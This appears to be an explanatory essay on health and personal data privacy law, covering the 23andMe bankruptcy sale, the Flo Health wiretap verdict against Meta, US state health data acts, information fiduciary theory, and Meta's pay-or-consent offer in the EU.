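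Richards could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with the company's promises. Since 2007, 23andMe had warned in its privacy statement that it might include customers' information in a sale of its assets. But some versions also had a summary saying that the company did not sell, lease or rent individual data without explicit consent, and other pages assured customers that they controlled their genetic information. The statement did not mention bankruptcy until June 2022, and Richards had particular doubts about the sale of data from people who had joined earlier, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*.

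The privacy ombudsman recommended asking every customer for separate, affirmative consent to the sale of their data. He based this partly on messages from worried customers, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*. Alternatively, he suggested letting the buyer store the data but not use it until each customer agreed. He also wanted relatives to be able to delete a dead customer's data.

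Walsh approved the sale on 27 June without requiring new consent from customers. He decided that only the formal privacy policy in force on the day of filing mattered under the bankruptcy provision, not older versions or statements elsewhere on the website. He acknowledged that a company could exploit this by rewriting its policy just before filing. But he rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy would exempt a bankrupt company from state laws on selling personal data. No court seems to have ruled on that question before, and his ruling protects customers of other failing companies.

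The result also had a practical justification. Many customers would never have answered a request for consent, so the buyer would have received much less usable data and probably paid less. The main creditors were victims of the breach, who had few other sources of compensation, so their money came largely from the sale of a business whose value lay in their own and other customers' data.

TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and to always let customers delete their data and leave the research programme. It also promised not to share personal information with insurers, to set up a privacy advisory board, to accept limits on future sales and to obey privacy laws that might have exempted it as a nonprofit. Customers got two years of identity-theft monitoring. Some of these commitments gave many customers more protection than they had before, so the sale arguably improved their position.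 A bidder with no history of running 23andMe might have offered less.

California tried to stop the sale while it appealed, but a federal district judge refused, partly because he doubted that the state had shown any harm to itself (Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*). An appeals court also let the sale go ahead. The buyer is now called 23andMe Research Institute.

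### A change of owner without a transfer

The structure of the deal matters for companies outside genetic testing. 23andMe moved its assets into a new subsidiary, which TTAM bought. Walsh wrote that this involved selling customer data "only in a technical sense" (quoted in OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder*, 2025). TTAM could instead have taken ownership of the original company through a reorganisation plan. The data would then have stayed in that company, and the state laws on transferring it would not have applied, although Wojcicki's nonprofit would have controlled the same records.

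Laws that require consent for a transfer of data can therefore miss a change in who controls it, which is what matters to customers. A customer may have trusted the founder with her DNA but not a drug company, and the website can keep its name under a new owner.

OpenAI's general policy says user data may pass to a successor, and its health privacy notice allows disclosure "in connection with a business transaction". Such clauses are standard, and a company could hardly merge without them. A buyer could acquire blood tests, bank transactions and years of conversations, along with models trained on some of that data. If a user deleted her account before the sale, the buyer would still get the models.

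OpenAI's privacy promises would only weakly bind a successor, which could presumably change them just as OpenAI can. In Law360's *23andMe’s Ch. 11 Sale Hinges On Patchwork Of Privacy Laws*, privacy lawyer Lucy Porter said that only certain state laws prevented a buyer of 23andMe from changing its privacy policy. Those genetic privacy laws generally apply to companies that sell DNA tests to consumers, so they probably don't protect the copy of a 23andMe report that someone uploads to a chatbot.

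The federal ban on deceptive practices gives customers some protection. In 2000 the bankrupt online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and the list was eventually destroyed instead of sold. Congress created the ombudsman rule five years later in response to such cases. But a company that has warned its users about a possible sale has not made Toysmart's promise. Its policy would probably allow the sale, so bankruptcy law might not require an ombudsman either. An ordinary merger would not go before a bankruptcy judge.

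European law gives people more protection because the GDPR applies to whoever holds their data. A new owner would need its own legal basis for using the data, and people could still ask for it to be erased. During the 23andMe bankruptcy, the British and Canadian regulators wrote to the US official overseeing it to say that their laws would continue to protect their residents, and they promised to send the buyer their report on the breach.

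In the American case, customers got their new protections largely because a famous company drew attention from more than 30 states, an ombudsman and the press. Users of a small health chatbot that runs out of money may get none of this. Congress could protect them by requiring every later owner of the data to keep the promises in force when it was collected, much as a right of way binds whoever buys the land. Richards proposed something similar, that each 23andMe customer's rights should depend on the terms she had signed up to. Walsh thought this unworkable for a bankruptcy court that must decide quickly whether to appoint an ombudsman, but a company could still keep a record of what it promised each customer.

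## Flo Health and American law on health data outside hospitals

The period-tracking app Flo apparently broke its own privacy policy. One version of the policy stated that "Third parties will not have access to our survey results". Yet from November 2016 to February 2019, Facebook received answers from the survey that every new user had to complete. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Flo in 2021 without fining it. In 2025 a jury found against Facebook's owner, Meta, which may have to pay billions of dollars.

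### How the answers reached Facebook

App developers usually include ready-made components from other companies, called software development kits (SDKs), in their apps. Facebook's kit recorded how people used an app and helped the developer advertise on Facebook. It also sent data to Facebook, which was why Facebook encouraged developers to use it.

Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested old versions of Flo as an expert witness for its users and recorded what they sent out. His evidence appears in the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

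If a new Flo user answered the first question, "How can we help you?", with "I want to get pregnant" and tapped "Next", Flo's code labelled the question R_CHOOSE_GOAL and the answer GOAL:GET_PREGNANT. It then called a function written by Facebook, which recorded both labels, added identifiers for the phone and sent everything to Facebook's servers, while the user saw only the next question.

| What the user did or saw | What Facebook received |
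|---|---|
| Chose "I want to get pregnant" | That goal, as a label |
| Entered the date of her last period | Only the word "known" |
| Entered her year of birth | Her age and age range |
| Saw her calendar | The day of her cycle, such as 16, and its phase, such as "after fertility window" |
| Nothing | Identifiers for her phone and for advertising |

Facebook got the day of her cycle, which Flo had calculated from the date of her last period, but not the date itself. Facebook could use the identifiers to match the data to her Facebook profile. The kit collected the same data from women who had no Facebook account.

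Flo also advertised on Facebook, and it chose the audiences for some of its ads using events the kit had recorded. Meta used data from its kit in machine learning models for advertising, so users could not withdraw their data completely, just as people cannot once their chats have trained a language model. Users could have tracked their periods on a paper calendar instead, but they could not compare the two options properly because Flo's terms were wrong.

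### A settlement without a fine

The Wall Street Journal reported on Flo's data sharing in February 2019, and Flo then stopped using Facebook's tracking, according to MedCity News (2021). In January 2021 the FTC (2021) accused Flo of passing on health data from millions of users after promising to keep it private. It named Facebook, Google and the analytics companies AppsFlyer and Flurry as recipients.

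The FTC made the settlement final that June. Flo had to get users' consent before sharing their health information, notify affected users, have an outsider review its practices, and instruct the companies that had received the data to destroy it. Flo paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

The FTC's main power is to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the case against Flo rested largely on deception. If Flo's policy had said plainly that Facebook would receive the survey answers, most of the case would have had no basis. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, also wanted to charge Flo under the Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule requires companies that hold health records outside HIPAA to report breaches, and the FTC can seek fines from those that don't.

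### What the jury had to decide

Erica Frasco, a Flo user, sued in the same month that the FTC announced its case, and other users' lawsuits were later combined with hers. Flurry and Google settled before the trial opened in San Francisco in July 2025. Flo settled during the trial, even though Judge James Donato had just told the users that their claim under California's medical confidentiality law faced "an insurmountable problem", because the evidence did not fit the law's definitions of a patient or a health care provider. California extended that law to reproductive health apps, but the change took effect in 2024, too late to apply to the users' claim.

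That left the claim against Meta under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against wiretapping. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had intentionally used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone taking part. Meta disputed each of these points.

Meta said it had recorded nothing, because Flo's app had sent it a separate, second-hand message. Donato answered that Facebook's code captured each answer as the user gave it. Meta also said that software was not a device, and Donato replied that the phone running the software was a device.

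Meta's argument about intent was more serious. Flo had decided which events to send, and Meta's terms told developers not to send health data. But a privacy policy manager at Meta testified that he had known since 2016 that the kit might transmit health information, and Meta did not restrict such data until several months after the period covered by the lawsuit. The jury could find intent if Meta had been substantially certain that it would record confidential communications. Donato thought the evidence as a whole was enough, but knowing that the kit might transmit health information is arguably less than substantial certainty, so intent may be one of Meta's better grounds for appeal.

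To show consent, Meta relied on a Facebook policy that said apps could send it information about "how you use their services". Donato held that a reasonable user might not understand this to include what she told a period tracker. The holding matters to AI companies because their policies often describe data in similarly broad terms.

The jury took about three hours to find unanimously against Meta on 1 August 2025. A Meta spokesperson called the users' claims "simply false" (MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*). The verdict does not bind other courts, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* (2025) describes it as a blueprint for other cases. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let four groups of Facebook users sue together over tracking tools on health care providers' websites (Law360's *Meta Users Win Class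 Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*).

Flo's promises helped show that users expected confidentiality. The wiretapping law is stricter than the ban on deception because it requires consent, but an app that openly announced the recording would probably not have violated either.

### Five thousand dollars or fifty

The California law sets damages at $5,000 per violation, and victims do not have to prove any loss. Meta objected that embarrassment was not an injury. Donato ruled that the injury occurred when someone recorded the conversation without consent, whatever happened afterwards.

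The users' lawyers want $5,000 for each member of the California class, which they estimate at 1.4 to 1.6 million people, for a total of $7 billion to $8 billion. *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of up to $6 billion, which corresponds to about 1.2 million people. Donato refused in September 2025 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta was already preparing an appeal (Grande, 2025, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*). An appeal normally has to wait for a final judgment. In August 2026 the amount had still not been decided, so no user was likely to receive money from Meta soon.

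The settlements are much smaller. Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and Flurry $3.5 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*. All three deny the allegations. About 12 to 13 million women nationwide qualify, so the total comes to less than $5 each. Women who file claims will get more than that, because most won't file. Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday* (2025) reports that the administrator expected 6 per cent to claim and that the lawyers predicted payments of $25 to $96. Donato called the 6 per cent claim rate a "failure".

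To find more of the women, their lawyers obtained about 3 million email addresses from Flo, planned to "enrich" them with another company's data, and were working with Meta to get IP addresses. In October 2026 Donato said he would approve the settlements, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5 per cent (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

A woman in Ohio who told Flo that she wanted a baby may get about $50, but a woman in California who did the same may get another $5,000, only because California law punishes recording a conversation without everyone's consent.

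### GoodRx and BetterHelp

In February 2023 the FTC used the Health Breach Notification Rule for the first time, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription medicines. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised not to share health information with advertisers, then uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as blood pressure medicine, so that Facebook could show them health ads. It also alleged that GoodRx had displayed a seal suggesting that its telehealth service complied with HIPAA. The FTC treated the unauthorised sharing as a breach that GoodRx should have reported, and the company paid $1.5 million.

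A month later the FTC announced a settlement with BetterHelp, an online therapy service. People who signed up answered questions about their mental health, and BetterHelp assured them the answers would stay private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp then told Facebook which users had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp ads. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million, which the FTC returned to about 800,000 customers, roughly $10 each.

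GoodRx and BetterHelp both settled without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC had also argued in both cases that sharing health data without clear consent was unfair in itself, whatever the company had promised. This argument could limit what companies may do, but because of the settlements, no judge ruled on it. The settlements permanently bar the two companies from sharing health data for advertising, but they do not bind other companies.

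For everyone else, federal law mostly punishes broken promises and leaves companies free to decide what to promise. If OpenAI had never promised not to train on conversations about medical records, for example, it would have little to fear from the FTC for doing so. State consumer law can work the same way, with far larger penalties. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its privacy practices (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

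A company that wants to avoid legal trouble can therefore promise less, as OpenAI did in November when it narrowed its health terms on advertising. Users who read the new notice are better informed but have less protection.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, the year after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Legislators feared that data from apps like Flo could expose women who sought abortions. The act has applied to larger companies since March 2024 and to small ones since June 2024, and it exempts no company because of its size.

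The act covers any information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future health. This includes conclusions drawn from other data, so a shop that infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant holds health data. The act excludes records that HIPAA protects and data governed by the federal financial privacy law.

A company may collect health data without consent only to the extent necessary to provide what the person requested. Collecting it for any other purpose requires opt-in consent, and sharing it requires a separate consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, nor does closing a pop-up window or agreeing through a misleading design.

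To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer, states the purpose and expires after a year. It may not refuse service to someone who won't sign. "Sale" includes exchanging data for anything of value, so trading data for free analytics also counts.

People can ask for a list of everyone who received their data, and they can have that data deleted. The company must pass a deletion request on to those recipients, who must delete their copies too. With this right in 2019, Flo's users in Seattle could have asked Flo to make Facebook delete their data, without waiting two years for the FTC.

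Both individuals and the state's attorney general can sue. In *Maxwell v. Amazon*, the first known case, a Washington resident alleged in February 2025 that Amazon had collected people's locations through its SDK in other companies' apps. Locations can be health data under the act if they suggest that someone was trying to get medical care. But individuals have to sue under the state's consumer protection law, which compensates only injuries to "business or property". A woman whose pregnancy becomes known to an advertiser usually has no such injury. She has stronger rights than Flo's Californian users, but she may find it much harder to win damages.

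Other states have copied parts of the act or gone further.

| State | Main rule | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Opt-in consent beyond the requested service; signed authorisation for sale | Attorney general and individuals |
| Nevada | Much the same | Attorney general |
| Virginia | Consent before a company obtains, shares or sells reproductive or sexual health information | Attorney general and individuals |
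| Maryland | Health data only where strictly necessary for the requested service; no sale | Attorney general |

Maryland's law differs most from the consent model because it does not let users consent to the sale of their health data. New York's legislature passed a strict health privacy bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. Businesses had complained that it was unworkable.

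### What an AI provider would have to do

Suppose the woman with high cholesterol lives in Seattle and connects her clinic records to ChatGPT. The clinic's copy is exempt from the Washington act because HIPAA protects it, but OpenAI's copy is not exempt. OpenAI can use the record to answer her question without a separate consent because it needs the record to provide the service.

Training a general model on the conversation is harder to call necessary. If it isn't necessary, OpenAI needs her opt-in consent, which its default training setting doesn't provide. Its best defence is probably that it removes identifying details from training copies, because the act does not cover properly de-identified data. But the act defines "collecting" to include almost any processing, which arguably includes removing those details. No court seems to have settled this.

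In Maryland, OpenAI might not be able to rely on consent, because it would have to show that training was strictly necessary for the service the user requested. It could argue that it can't maintain a good health assistant without learning from real conversations, but Anthropic and Microsoft launched similar services without training on their users' conversations.

Deletion is simpler before her data is used for training. OpenAI would have to delete the records and any conversations and memories about her health, and tell its contractors to do the same. The Washington act doesn't specify whether a model trained on her words must also be deleted. And it can't protect her from a federal court order to preserve evidence, like the 2025 order that required OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

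Congress could replace this patchwork. In November 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor from Louisiana, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act. It would have the federal health department write rules similar to HIPAA's for companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, such as the makers of health apps and smartwatches. The My Body, My Data Act, which Democrats reintroduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would limit companies to the reproductive health data they need for the service, unless the user expressly consents to more, and would let individuals sue. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. A broader privacy bill failed in 2024, partly over whether it should override state laws and let people sue.

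### Companies as fiduciaries

Under the state laws, whether a company may use a person's data depends mostly on whether she agreed to that use. Some legal scholars think the test should be whether the use betrays her. They want to treat companies that hold personal data as fiduciaries, which are people or firms legally required to act in someone else's interests, such as lawyers and trustees.

Jack Balkin of Yale Law School developed the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). People depend on online companies much as they depend on doctors. They have to reveal a great deal, they can't check what happens to it, and the companies encourage them to trust. Balkin would therefore impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on the companies and on anyone who receives the data from them. He accepts that these duties would be weaker than a doctor's, since users expect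 Facebook to make money from advertising, but they would still bar a company from winning people's trust and then using their data against them.

Balkin's model could also help defend privacy laws against free-speech challenges. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescription records for marketing, on the grounds that it burdened free speech. Companies can use that decision to attack privacy laws. Balkin argues that lawyers have no free-speech right to sell their clients' secrets, and that the same reasoning could protect rules for data companies.

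Neil Richards, the ombudsman in the 23andMe bankruptcy, and Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University propose a stronger version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Consent would not excuse a breach, because people asked to agree to dozens of policies cannot protect themselves by reading them. If the woman let ChatGPT use her cholesterol reading to choose ads for a useless supplement, her consent would satisfy most privacy laws but not this duty. Her best interests can be hard to determine, however. She might sincerely want OpenAI to train on her conversations, and a duty of loyalty should leave room for that.

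Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's version in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), two years before Khan became head of the FTC. They pointed out that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as Facebook was, already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and doubted that such a company could also serve its users when it earned its money by collecting their data and holding their attention. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but their income doesn't usually depend on telling advertisers about their patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that calling the companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reducing their power or changing how they make money.

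Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law while pursuing profit, so a statutory duty to users would come first, just as safety rules do. His reply addresses the point about shareholders but not the one about advertising. A duty of loyalty would fit a chatbot funded by subscriptions fairly well, because its paying users are its customers, just as patients are a doctor's customers. It would fit ChatGPT's Free and Go plans less well, since advertisers pay for part of the service.

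Under Khan, the FTC dealt with this conflict more directly in the GoodRx and BetterHelp settlements. They forbid the companies to share health data for advertising, even if a user would agree, rather than requiring them to weigh users' interests against advertising income.

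## Meta's choice between paying and accepting tracking

In November 2023 Meta asked its European users either to let it use their personal data to choose their ads or to pay €9.99 a month for Facebook and Instagram without ads. Lawyers call this kind of offer pay-or-consent. Shoppers in the Pittsburgh gift card experiment had put a price on privacy in amounts of a dollar or two, whereas Meta set the price itself and offered it to a few hundred million people, most of whom had used its services for years without paying.

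### What the GDPR requires of consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or later withdraw it without suffering for it. Authorities must look closely at any company that makes a service depend on consent to data use the service doesn't need. Organizations also should not rely on consent where they have much more power than the person, as employers do.

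Consent is specific if the person can agree to one purpose and refuse another. It is unambiguous if she actively gives it, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. It is informed only if she can easily work out what will follow from agreeing. The European Court of Justice set that standard in 2020 in a case about the telephone company Orange Romania, according to *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis of Meta's offers by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

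Meta had avoided these conditions for years by relying on other legal grounds. It first argued that personalised ads were part of its contract with users, then that it had a legitimate interest in showing them. Regulators rejected both arguments, which left consent as its remaining legal ground.

### The judgment of July 2023

The idea of charging a fee came from a European Court of Justice ruling of 4 July 2023. The case began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, barred Meta from combining users' Facebook activity with data from other websites and apps without their consent. Meta appealed, and the German judges sent questions to the European court.

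The Court held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but its dominance is an important reason to doubt that users chose freely, and the company must prove that they did. Users must be able to refuse data use that the service doesn't need without giving up the service. Meta therefore had to offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that data use.

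Later disputes have centered on those words. The Court did not say when a fee is necessary, how much is appropriate, or whether a company may offer the paid version as the only alternative to tracking.

### What refusing cost

| Monthly price | Original offer | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First account, on the web | €9.99 | €5.99 |
| First account, in the phone app | €12.99 | €7.99 |
| Each further account, on the web | €6 | €4 |
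| Each further account, in the phone app | €8 | €5 |
| Facebook and Instagram by phone, per year | €251.88 | €155.88 |

Meta began charging for additional accounts in March 2024. In its public compliance summary, Meta (2026) attributes the higher price in the apps to Apple's and Google's fees.

One way to judge whether a fee is appropriate is to compare it with what the company loses when a user refuses tracking. Meta's European revenue in 2023 was roughly €70 per Facebook user there, so a person with both Facebook and Instagram accounts on her phone would have paid more than three times that amount for a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because people who can afford a subscription are probably worth more than average to advertisers, but a user would have to be worth far more than average to close that gap.

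### Whether a price makes the refusal free

The best argument for Meta is that nobody is entitled to a free social network. A user who refuses both to pay and to accept tracking wants other people to cover the cost. Several European newspapers had made the same offer before Meta, and some national regulators had accepted it in principle. Lamb (2025), writing for Meta in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, pointed out that telecoms, broadband and news are at least as essential as social media and that nobody expects them to be free. On this view, consent to tracking is freely given when there is a paid alternative, because users can refuse tracking and keep the service.

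In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 08/2024 that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between tracking and a fee. The opinion did not ban fees, but it urged platforms to consider a third option, free of charge, with ads that depend on little or no personal data.

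One reason for the Board's position is that people can't leave a dominant network as easily as they can switch newspapers. A mother whose child's football club announces its matches on Facebook gains nothing by joining a rival that the club doesn't use. Another reason is that the fee is the same for a student and a banker, so only the banker can easily pay to avoid tracking. Fees also add up across services. If ten of them each charged €5.99 a month, avoiding tracking on all of them would cost about €719 a year.

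The subscription also bundles the removal of ads with the removal of tracking, so someone who objects only to tracking has to pay for both. This objection seems the hardest for Meta to answer, because magazines sold advertising for a century without knowing what their readers did elsewhere. Under the original offer, consent was also harder to withdraw than to give, since a user could consent with a click but could take it back only by paying every month or leaving.

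Consent to tracking can probably still be freely given when refusing means paying a fee, if the service is easy to replace and the fee roughly covers the income the company loses by not tracking. Meta's original offer met neither condition.

Meta challenged the Board's opinion in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case as partly inadmissible and partly without any legal foundation, according to CADE's *EU Court dismisses Meta's challenge to EDPB's 'consent or pay' opinion*. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice in July 2025, arguing that the lower court's reasoning was "contradictory and insufficient" (MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025)).

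### The fine of April 2025

The first penalty for the offer came under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates a few very large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. As Macfarlanes' *Brussels vs Big Tech* explains, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main services with data from another unless users have had a "specific choice" and have consented as the GDPR requires. The less personalised version must be equivalent to the other, except where having less data directly makes it worse.

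On 23 April 2025 the European Commission decided that Meta had broken this rule and fined it €200 million. The decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had to choose between paying and accepting tracking, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. In its summary, the Commission cites the imbalance of power, the possible harm to users and the lack of an equivalent, less personalised alternative.

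The legal scholar Barczentewicz writes in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business* that if Meta lets anyone in the EU use the service free of charge, it can't charge those who refuse to have their data combined. The law allows Meta to offer those users a lower-quality service, but the Commission treated the fee as a condition of access, which goes further. Barczentewicz, a critic of the decision, complains that the Commission ignored small businesses that depend on cheap, well-aimed advertising. The harm to these businesses, such as a bakery that can't find nearby customers, is real, and they had no part in the bargain between Meta and its users.

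He also notes that the ban on charging comes from the "specific choice" requirement, which exists only in the Digital Markets Act. The decision therefore doesn't settle when the GDPR allows a fee, and it doesn't apply to companies that aren't gatekeepers, such as most newspapers.

The €200 million fine, which Meta earns in roughly half a day, could have reached about €15 billion, a tenth of its worldwide turnover. The more serious threat was further penalties for as long as Meta failed to comply. Meta asked the General Court to annul the fine, arguing among other things that the Commission misread the 2023 judgment (MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025)). Lamb called it "perplexing" that the Commission had set aside a ruling by the EU's highest court on the same business model. The text gives him some support, since the Court did mention a fee, but the Court also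 required an equivalent alternative and was interpreting a different law.

### A third option

Meta had added a third option in November 2024, when it also cut its prices. Free users could now choose "less personalised ads". According to Lamb, these use almost 90 per cent less data. They still depend on the user's age, gender, location and device, what they view during the session, and which ads they have clicked.

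Users first chose between paying and seeing ads. A screen then told them they were "all set", although they had not yet chosen between the two kinds of ads. BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never reached that second choice.

Meta removed that screen and has shown users a revised sequence since January 2026. Someone who picks the free version must still agree to the use of her personal data for ads before she sees the less personalised option, but she can no longer finish without choosing. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described this as the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice, which suggests that the Commission did not think the 2024 version had offered one.

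BEUC found the new sequence better but still unlawful. It objects that the first screen leaves out the most important option, that Meta describes the less personalised ads mainly by their drawbacks, and that advertising breaks interrupt people who choose those ads. Having less data makes an ad less relevant, but it doesn't explain why the user has to wait for it to finish. BEUC also suspects that the fully personalised option is already selected for most users, because Meta carried over their settings from the earlier sequence. The Pittsburgh experiment suggests that many people may keep an inherited setting.

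Other campaigners went further. Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which the privacy organisation noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also signed, asks for three options on the first screen. It argues that even the less personalised ads need consent, because what someone likes and how long they look at it in a single Instagram session can reveal a great deal about them. Users would then choose between consenting to personalised ads, consenting to less personalised ads, and paying a fee.

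Meta maintains that its current offer goes well beyond what the law requires. It told investors in early 2026 that it had "recently aligned with the European Commission" on the changes. The Commission was more careful in its wording, acknowledging Meta's undertaking and saying it would collect evidence on the new model's effects and uptake. It does not appear to have ruled on the model since.

### How many people pay, and how many refuse

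Meta's summary includes no figures for how many Europeans subscribe or choose less personalised ads, but Timo Müller-Tribbensee, Klaus Miller and Bernd Skiera (2024) studied European news publishers that ask readers to either pay or accept tracking. Nearly everyone accepted tracking rather than pay, and the publishers did not lose visitors. The researchers estimated that a publisher could earn about 16 per cent more this way than with an ordinary cookie banner, because it could track more people. The price of avoiding tracking was also higher than the advertising income from a reader who accepted it.

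People answer very differently when refusing is free. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and users can say no without paying. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about one user in eight worldwide agreed. Another company, AppsFlyer, later put the figure at nearly half of those who saw the question. The estimates differ partly because the companies counted different groups. Both companies worked for app developers. Even so, by either estimate, at least half of the users counted refused.

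The gap can't be attributed to price alone, because these were different people using different services. But it is far too wide for the acceptance rate under pay-or-consent to measure how many people are content to be tracked. A user who won't pay €5.99 has shown that she values avoiding tracking and ads at less than that, but she may still object to both.

Lamb offers some evidence that users lose by refusing tracking. People with less personalised ads closed almost 800 per cent more ads for reasons such as being irrelevant or repetitive, and the ads led to 70 per cent fewer purchases and other actions on Meta's own sites. The first figure supports personalisation, though Meta designed the alternative and had little reason to make it pleasant. The second measures the loss to advertisers. It also shows how much the data is worth, which weakens the claim that the service is free.

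### Whether data can be a payment

EU institutions have disagreed over whether people can pay with personal data. In 2015 the Commission proposed a law on digital content that treated personal data as something consumers could give instead of money. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU institutions on privacy, objected in a March 2017 opinion. He argued that data protection is a fundamental right, so the law should not treat personal data as a mere commodity. He compared the trade in personal data to the market in live human organs, which the law need not approve just because it exists.

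The final law, Directive 2019/770, adopted his principle and kept most of the effect of the Commission's proposal. Its preamble says that personal data cannot be considered a commodity, but its rules protect consumers who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet a legal duty. If someone gives an app her contacts instead of paying and the app doesn't work, the company has to repair it or let her end the contract.

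The directive treats data somewhat differently from money. A customer who paid €10 for a faulty app can ask for part of it back, but personal data such as an address book can't be partly refunded. To make up for this, the directive lets people who gave only data end the contract over a minor fault, while those who paid money need a more serious one.

Giving personal data for a service also differs from paying money because the user can later withdraw consent to the data's use. The GDPR takes precedence over the directive, so she can do this the day after signing up. The directive leaves the consequences for the contract to national law. German law lets the company end the contract if it can't reasonably continue, but forbids it to claim compensation from her.

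This compromise seems sensible. Buttarelli worried that accepting data as payment would turn a right into something people could sell permanently, and the rules on withdrawal prevent that. If the law had not recognised the exchange, people who gave data would have had fewer rights when a service was faulty than people who paid money.

If data has economic value, a service that collects it is arguably not "free". Italy's competition authority fined Facebook in 2018 for telling people the service was free without explaining that it made money from their data. BEUC makes the same complaint about Meta's current option, "use free of charge with ads". In September 2025 Germany's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice whether advertising an online service as free misleads consumers when the company exploits their data.

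A British competition claim could set a price on the use of Facebook users' data. Millions of users are seeking "user damages", roughly the fee they could reasonably have charged for that use, and Meta has lost an appeal to exclude that type of damages from the claim (Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*).

### The cost of reading the terms

People need some understanding of what they are choosing, even when the choice is free and the screen is clear. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how long it would take Americans to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an average American visited 1,462 different sites a year.

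1,462 sites × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year

Reading the policies would take each person 40 minutes a day, or about 54 billion hours a year for the 221 million Americans then online. McDonald and Cranor valued that time at $781 billion a year, counting time spent reading at work as more expensive than time at home and allowing for people who only skim. That is far more than the $21 billion or so that American companies spent in 2007 on online advertising, which many of the policies existed to support.

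The estimate assumes that everyone reads everything once a year. In practice a few careful readers, journalists and regulators can find bad terms for everyone else, as the Stanford audit of chatbot policies did. Chatbots can also summarise a policy in seconds, but a summary of a vague policy is still vague. The Stanford team read every page and still had to guess what "may" meant. Users also can't negotiate the terms, even if they understand them perfectly.

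Daniel Solove, who disputes the privacy paradox, argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people can't protect themselves with the rights to notice, access and choice that the law gives them. They deal with too many companies, and nobody can foresee the effects of combining their data. Lawmakers could forbid harmful uses whatever people agree to, but that would be paternalistic, because it would take away choices some people would sincerely make, such as giving medical data to research.

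The legal scholar Heidi Hurd had written that consent works moral magic, turning a trespass into a dinner party. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove argues that most consent to data use, in Europe as well as America, is too close to a fiction to have that power, and that better consent screens won't change this much. He proposes that the law treat such consent as murky and let it give a company only a weak and limited licence. The licence would not cover uses that people don't expect, that create unreasonable risks or that work against them.

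Under this approach, a click on Meta's "use free of charge with ads" might permit ads based on what the user does on Facebook, but not a profile built from her visits to other companies' websites. Whether the user clicked freely would then matter less, because the click would permit less. But judges would have to decide what people expect, and companies would learn the limits only by being sued. The Digital Markets Act is cruder but sets out beforehand what Meta must offer.

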